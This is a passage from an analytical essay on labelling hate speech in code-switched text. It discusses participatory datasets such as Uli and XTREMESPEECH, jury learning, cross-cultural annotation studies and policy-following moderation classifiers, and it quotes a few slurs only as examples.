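Participants had more control over which posts went into XTREMESPEECH, the dataset by Maronikolakis and colleagues. Thirteen independent fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya entered 20,297 passages they came across on social media and in messaging groups. One Kenyan post suggests that horrible things happen only in the part of the country where the Luo people live. It contains no slur, so a keyword search would probably miss it, and an outsider might not see why it was inflammatory.

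The fact-checkers labelled each passage as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Derogatory speech called for some moderation, while the other two usually called for removal. Attacks on politicians, the media or the state normally counted only as derogatory, to protect political debate.

Unlike Uli, XTREMESPEECH records which passages mix languages. Mixed passages make up 23% of the Indian passages and 40% of the Kenyan ones. But the rule for identifying them was crude, because a single English hashtag was enough for a Hindi post to count as mixed.

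In India, a second fact-checker who read the same passages agreed with the first about severity only 40% of the time, and about dangerous passages only 5%. They agreed well on whom a passage attacked, with a kappa of 0.81. Part of the disagreement came from the definition of "dangerous", which required an influential speaker and an audience with fears to exploit. The person who found a passage might know these things, but the second fact-checker saw only the text. Uli's annotators had disagreed for a similar reason.

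The dataset cannot show whether participation reduces false positives, because the fact-checkers collected no harmless posts. They did not always belong to the groups under attack. Both Kenyan fact-checkers were men, for example, while about 400 of the Kenyan passages were directed at women.

### Does participation reduce errors?

The best argument for participation is that affected people know things outsiders do not. While adding to Uli's slur list, contributors pointed out that words such as *randi*, a Hindi insult for a woman, also demean sex work as a profession, and suggested a new category for this. Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024) quotes a Tamil annotator who says slurs can change from one city to the next. Mistaking a slur for a compliment is a factual error that someone who knows the word can correct.

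Researchers could measure how much this knowledge improves a classifier by having affected people and outsiders label the same posts, training one classifier on each set of labels, and comparing the errors. Arora and colleagues cite a 2016 study of English tweets by Zeerak Waseem, in which systems trained on feminist activists' labels outperformed systems trained on amateurs' labels. This result supports using expert labellers, but the study did not test bilingual text. Activists' labels also did not remove the bias against African American English that Davidson and colleagues measured.

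Neither Uli nor XTREMESPEECH made this comparison for code-switched posts, so neither project can show that participation lowered error rates for bilingual speakers. *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence*, a pilot study by Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues, had crowdworkers relabel a widely used sexism dataset. Their labels seemed to vary with their ethnicity but not with their underlying attitudes. The study did not compare an affected community with outsiders.

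The evidence for local data is better. For *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recruited three annotators each in India, Kenya and Nigeria to label 9,600 YouTube comments, many of them code-mixed. The annotators judged whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether negatively, positively or neutrally. Small classifiers trained on these labels did much better than a generic toxicity classifier. They also matched the best general language models, which had seen no labelled examples, at a much lower cost.

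In this case, local labels mainly saved money compared with the best models, although they greatly improved on the older kind of tool. The toxicity classifier was also at a disadvantage because it had not learned the annotators' task. Koch and colleagues found that a classifier trained in one country did poorly in the others. XTREMESPEECH shows a similar but less consistent pattern. A model trained on Indian passages recognised 74% of the dangerous Indian ones, compared with 32% for a model trained on Kenyan passages, but both recognised fewer than 10% of the exclusionary ones. These results are evidence that a country's own posts are useful for training, but they do not show whether it matters who labels them.

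Changing the annotators can also change what counts as an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders label 30 of 100 code-switched posts abusive and affected people label 40 abusive, with 25 posts in common. A classifier that learned the affected people's labels perfectly would make no errors by their standard, but by the outsiders' standard it would wrongly flag 15 of 70 harmless posts and miss 5 of 30 abusive ones. If the outsiders had misunderstood the words, their standard would be worse. But if both groups understood the posts and disagreed about what people should tolerate, developers would have to decide whose view counts, which is the problem jury learning is designed to address.

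Uli's participants were experts on abuse because they had received it, so their help should mainly reduce false negatives. False positives hurt people whose harmless posts a system flags, such as a man who swears at his friends in Hindi. These people had no particular voice in the project, and the participants had accepted some over-moderation. Some people, like the Tamil journalist in CDT's study, belong to both groups. But a project to stop bilingual speakers from being wrongly flagged would need to recruit people who have had that experience.

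### What it costs the annotators

*Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Arora and Prabhakar, 2024) reports that fatigue was the most prominent reaction to hate speech among the people Uli consulted. The project then asked some of the same people to read thousands more tweets, many of them abusive, and one annotator congratulated the team on building a "perfect torture machine". Annotators had to imagine different targets for each tweet and answer three questions, at an expected rate of 40 posts an hour.

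The published counts imply about 32,700 separate judgements. At 40 an hour, that is roughly 820 hours, or about 50 for each of the sixteen annotators, excluding training. The team paid them per post and let them skip questions or leave at any time.

Tattle changed its methods for a later project, in which 23 people wrote Hindi prompts to test the safety of chatbots. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) draws on an eight-month study of Tattle in 2024, and its lead researcher also helped with the project. Contributors met online at most once a week, for 90 minutes, and could open the documents only during these sessions. They worked in groups, could talk instead of typing, and had access to counselling. These measures limit the harm of reading abuse, but they don't remove the need for people to read it.

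Tattle paid these contributors 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the usual rate for such work in India, and later shared the leftover budget among them. Most of those interviewed were satisfied, but one former contributor had declined to join because the pay was too low. Maronikolakis and colleagues paid €1.50 for each new passage, or about €30,000 for the whole dataset.

Tattle paid well for labelling, which made its work look expensive to funders, who were unlikely to support larger datasets made this way. The cost would be trivial for a large platform. At Tattle's later rate, all the labelling for Uli would have cost about $11,000, plus the cost of recruiting people and developing the guidelines.

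### Who speaks for a community

Uli's sixteen annotators cannot represent all the women and LGBTQIA+ people who use Hindi, Tamil or Indian English. They were mostly urban, and activists may notice or object to things that other people ignore. Participants at the failed workshop pointed out that Twitter was mainly for an English-speaking urban elite, and that images did more harm than text. A dataset of tweets therefore leaves out much of the abuse that poorer or rural women receive.

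A company's own staff are usually even less representative, so this is a better argument for recruiting more widely than for leaving affected people out. It is also a reason to keep each annotator's labels, as Arora and colleagues did, so that later users can see the disagreements. In Nigeria, Koch and colleagues' three annotators could not reach a majority on how 19% of gender-related comments treated gender. Some read phrases such as "man must hustle" as description, while others read them as a stereotype or a judgement about how men should behave. A larger panel would give a better picture of such divisions but would not remove them.

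The labels also become outdated, because slurs and coded phrases change quickly and Uli's newest tweets are from 2021. Tattle can add a new slur to its list in minutes, which may be one reason the list has outlasted interest in the classifier. Keeping a classifier current requires new posts and new labels, so someone has to pay annotators regularly. Volunteers help by suggesting words, but they are less likely to report that an old insult has become friendly.

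### Labels without power over the platforms

Even perfect labels give the people who made them no say over what a platform removes. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that including people in a dataset does not make amends for past neglect unless those people can also hold companies to account. They cite works that warn of companies co-opting participation, including *Power to the People?* (2022) by Abeba Birhane and colleagues. A company could use Uli's labels and advertise its work with Indian women without changing its rules or appeals process.

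Uli avoids part of this problem because the reader decides what to hide. But the abusive post stays visible to everyone else, and the plugin doesn't help a writer whose post a platform has wrongly deleted.

Tattle considered charging platforms for the slur list, sharing the income with contributors, and giving them a say in how companies could use the list. These plans were hard to carry out. Many contributors had more urgent worries than online abuse, including physical violence, and thought Tattle should decide about licences. Most were willing to let platforms have the data for free if it protected even a few people. One called the arrangement unfair but said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option". Another, who had previously worked with Tattle as a researcher, wanted more independence and control over the data.

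The majority's position is reasonable, since refusing to share the list would not give its makers more influence and might leave more abuse online. But free access gives a company no reason to offer anything in return. Contributors could ask for specific commitments, such as published error rates for mixed-language posts or a right to challenge the rule behind a removal. A small organisation has little power to insist on such terms, so a regulator or many groups acting together would probably have to do it.

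## Jury learning: choosing whose judgement counts when annotators disagree

Uli's team published every annotator's answers, but developers usually keep only the majority answer. Majority voting is a poor way to settle disagreements about a mixed-language post, because the annotators in the minority may be the only ones who understood it.

### What a majority vote discards

Suppose five annotators label two invented posts, and only two of the five read Hindi.

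| Post | Two who read Hindi | Three who read only English | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nice speech, kutte* ("dog", an insult), sent to a stranger | Abusive | Harmless | Harmless |
| *You bastard, tumne toh kamaal kar diya!* ("you did brilliantly!"), sent to a friend | Harmless | Abusive | Abusive |

The majority label is wrong for both posts, so a classifier that labelled them correctly would be marked wrong twice. Anyone who received only the majority labels could not tell a 3–2 vote from a unanimous one.

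Assigning more annotators to each post makes this worse if the mix of people stays the same. Suppose 30% of the available annotators read Hindi and everyone else misjudges posts that contain it. If five annotators are chosen at random for each post, Hindi readers form a majority on about 16% of the posts, compared with about 2% if 25 are chosen.

### Predicting a chosen jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed predicting each annotator's judgement separately, then letting the operator of the classifier choose whose judgements count. Their method adapts the software that recommends films, which predicts how one person will rate something from that person's past ratings and those of similar people. It works as follows:

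1. A language model turns a comment into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. During training, the system also learns a list of numbers for each annotator and for each group the annotator belongs to, such as women or conservatives.
3. A neural network combines these lists and predicts the rating that this annotator would give this comment, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
4. The operator specifies a jury, usually of 12 people, by describing who should fill each seat.
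5. The system randomly picks annotators who fit the descriptions, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this 100 times, with a new random jury each time.
6. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. The system calls the comment toxic if the verdict is 1 or more.

Suppose the system predicts that annotators who read Hindi would give the *kutte* post 2.5 and the others would give it 0.2. A 12-person jury with four Hindi readers averages (4 × 2.5 + 8 × 0.2) / 12 = 0.97, so the post counts as harmless. If a fifth Hindi reader replaces one of the other jurors, the average rises to 1.16 and the post counts as toxic. The five Hindi readers are a minority, but they decide the outcome because the average reflects how strongly jurors feel.

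Gordon and colleagues also built a search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If the jury has *p*ₖ seats for group *k* and the altered jury has *p*ₖ\*, the search minimises Σ(*p*ₖ − *p*ₖ\*)² while keeping the total number of seats the same. Replacing one juror is enough to reverse the verdict on the *kutte* post, so an operator would see that the verdict is fragile.

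The make-up of the jury can also depend on the comment. Gordon and colleagues suggest adding women when a comment concerns women's issues. A platform could fill every seat with Hindi readers when a post contains Hindi, if its dataset recorded which annotators read Hindi.

### How often the jury changed the decision

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. Two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether it was toxic at all. The table shows how far predictions were from individual annotators' ratings of new comments.

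| Information used for the prediction | Average error, on the scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.90 |
| Comment and the annotator's groups | 0.81 |
| Comment, groups and the individual annotator | 0.61 |

The model that used only the comment was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.87 for white annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60. Its errors also partly cancel out when it averages its predictions for several people. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, its predictions of the group's average rating were off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model.

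The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. On average, the 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool would have supplied. These juries changed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose classification changed, compared with 37.2% on the others.

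The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of choosing different people, because the comparison also changed the prediction method. A jury with the same make-up as the original pool might also have reversed some of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversals were not necessarily improvements, since the study had no independent standard for the right answer.

### How much nationality and ethnicity reveal

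Operators choose jurors mainly by demographic traits, but these traits only weakly predict what a person will find offensive. When Gordon and colleagues removed the information about individual annotators and kept only their groups, the system lost about two-thirds of its advantage over the standard model.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, found a similar pattern across 21 countries. They analysed the D3CODE dataset, in which 4,309 people rated 4,554 English comments for offensiveness. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for world regions. Regional averages still ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in a group of East and Southeast Asian countries to 1.19 in the Arab countries, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 4.

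Participants also answered a questionnaire about their moral values. Those who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm rated the comments as more offensive, as did those who cared more about purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), but the effects were small. A care score one point above the national average, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with an offensiveness rating 0.14 points higher. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points. Asking annotators about their morals would therefore explain only a little of the variation between individuals, much as questions about racist beliefs explained little of how annotators rated African American English.

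*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts labelled as hate or not by 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people from each country judged each post. The majorities in all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts, which at first suggests a bigger role for nationality.

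However, small groups often disagree even when nationality plays no part. Lee and colleagues pooled the annotators from all five countries and drew random groups of five. Two such groups agreed on about 81% of posts, while two national groups agreed on 78.8% on average, so nationality added only about two percentage points of disagreement. The groups from Singapore and South Africa differed more, agreeing on 74.0%. Even that difference may not be entirely cultural, because the researchers recruited annotators through different companies in different countries.

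Larger panels reduce this noise. If 40% of people find a chatbot's reply unsafe, a majority of a random panel of five will still call it unsafe about 32% of the time. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes about 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from people in India and the United States, and about 120 for each of another 350, from Americans only. In the American set, Latino raters agreed with one another most by one measure and white raters by two others, so it is hard to say which group has the most unified view, and a single juror cannot represent a whole ethnic group.

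None of these datasets can show how bilingual people judge code-switched posts.

| Dataset | Code-switched text | Traits recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Comments used for jury learning | Not identified | Gender, race, education, politics, age, parenthood, importance of religion |
| CREHate | Some, but not marked | Nationality, gender, race, education, age, politics, religion |
| DICES | Not identified | Country, gender, ethnicity, age, education |
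| D3CODE | Not identified | Country, gender, age, social status, moral values |

D3CODE's participants had to report fluent English. Many of those in Egypt, India or Nigeria surely speak another language too, but the published participant traits do not include other languages spoken. CREHate contains a Singaporean post with a Hokkien swear word and the Malay word for pork. In their list of reasons for disagreement, Lee and colleagues put code-switching under "ungrammatical", next to typing errors, although a code-switched sentence can follow the rules of Singlish.

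The ability to read a language is a better basis for choosing jurors than ethnicity. Ethnicity only slightly changes how likely a person is to give a particular answer, but someone who reads no Hindi can only guess whether *kutte* is an insult. Developers can also test reading ability by asking annotators to translate a few posts. The remaining jurors would still disagree, but they would all understand the message.

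### Jurors who cannot read the post

CREHate shows how guesses get into the labels. British annotators answered "I don't know" for 10.4% of the Singaporean posts, about three times as often as Singaporeans did. The instructions encouraged annotators to choose "hate" or "non-hate" where possible and warned that they could lose their submission if they repeatedly answered "I don't know". Lee and colleagues then based each country's label on five definite answers, so a guess could affect a post's label but an "I don't know" could not.

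Jury learning would reproduce those guesses, because it learns how each annotator tends to answer, whether or not they understood what they were labelling. If 12 people who read only English had labelled Hinglish posts, a model that predicted their verdict perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

The software can have the same problem even when the jurors are bilingual. Gordon and colleagues used BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, to represent each comment. If BERTweet splits *kutte* into meaningless fragments, the system will misjudge how every juror would react. Taking the median of 100 juries protects against errors about a few jurors, but as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, it helps less when the system is wrong about most of them. All 100 juries could then call the *kutte* post harmless, and the operator would take their agreement as a sign of certainty.

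Jury learning for bilingual text would need a multilingual model and many more bilingual annotators than most projects can recruit. Uli has about 2,000 judgements per annotator, compared with a minimum of 20 in Gordon and colleagues' dataset, so a model might learn each person's views well. But Uli had only five or six annotators in each language, too few to fill one 12-person jury, let alone 100 different ones.

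Asking a language model to imitate the missing people would be cheaper, but early results were poor. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 matched the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7%. When the researchers asked it to judge whether posts were hateful in Singapore, it matched the Singaporean labels slightly less often, 73.3% of the time. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may do better. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate groups of people, includes the DICES ratings and groups the raters by country, age, gender and education. A good score on those groups would not show that a model could imitate people who speak Tamil at home and English at work.

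Training on each country's labels worked better. Lee and colleagues added a country tag to the start of every post so that one classifier could learn five sets of norms. This raised the HateBERT classifier's macro-F1 on the Singaporean labels from 63.7 to 71.9. Part of the gain may come from extra data, because the tagged version was trained on all five countries' labels, while the original was trained only on Singapore's.

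### Who chooses the jury

Jurors who understand every word of a post can still disagree about whether a platform should allow it. If a southern Nigerian jokingly called someone *aboki*, a jury of northerners might flag the post, while a jury of southerners might leave it up. Jury learning can predict both verdicts, but the operator still has to decide how many seats each group gets, and could exclude northerners to silence their complaints.

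Gordon and colleagues concede that their method does not guarantee fairness and that an operator could deliberately exclude a relevant group. But they argue that ordinary classifiers already have an implicit jury, which nobody chose openly. In their dataset, that jury was 74% white. An implicit jury also need not reflect the norms of the country where a company is based. Davani and colleagues found that Perspective's scores matched majority votes from Latin America and the Arab countries more closely than those from North America. They suggest this may be because companies recruit many crowdworkers in poorer countries.

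Making the choice of jurors explicit is an improvement only if people outside the company can see it. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the make-up of each jury and letting anyone test how a different jury would decide. Otherwise, a company could avoid blame for an unpopular removal by presenting it as the community's verdict, even though the company chose the jurors.

The word "jury" also makes the process sound more participatory than it is. The jurors are predictions based on annotators' past labels, and the annotators never see the new post. They cannot ask what a word means, explain it to one another or change their minds, as Uli's annotators could when they discussed disagreements and helped to revise the guidelines. Some traits that would make a jury more representative, such as sexual orientation, are also dangerous for annotators to disclose in many countries.

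### Classifiers that follow a written policy

If a classifier reads a written policy, its operator can change the rules without collecting new labels. One such classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, came out in October 2025, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). *CourtGuard* (2026) includes a policy of this kind, which lists violating and allowed content for each category. For example, the policy assigns 1 to medical advice without a disclaimer and 0 to general educational information.

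Developers can apply a policy in different ways. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes giving a small safety model the whole policy of the social network Bluesky ten times, asking about a different type of harm each time. If all ten scores are below 0.5, the post counts as safe. Otherwise, it gets the label with the highest score. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a multilingual classifier, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, that can write out its reasoning and name the categories violated before it gives a verdict, so that a person can check the decision.

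A written policy has advantages for bilingual communities. A Hindi-speaking forum could write, "Allow *kamini* as a tease between friends, but remove it when someone uses it to abuse a stranger." Members could read the rule, object to it and have it changed the same day. With jury learning, they would have to infer the norm from thousands of ratings. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, a policy is prescriptive, while a jury preserves individuals' descriptive judgements.

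However, the model still has to interpret both the policy and the post. It must recognise *kamini* in several spellings and work out whether the writer and reader are friends, which the text may not show. Even when given RabakBench's own definitions, gpt-oss-safeguard scored lower on Singlish than a program that flagged everything would. Written reasoning can help a moderator find such mistakes, but only a moderator who knows the language will notice when a convincing explanation is based on a mistranslation.

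Giving people a definition doesn't stop them from interpreting it differently. Davani and colleagues gave half their participants a definition of extremely offensive language, and the differences between regions were smaller in that half but still significant. When a language model applies a definition, its output also reflects some interpretation, and the operator may not know whose.

A forum could find out where its classifier goes wrong by asking several bilingual members to label a few hundred mixed-language posts under the same policy. If the members agree on a label but the classifier gives a different one, it has probably misread the post or misapplied the rule. If the members disagree, they may need a clearer rule or may have to decide whose view should prevail.
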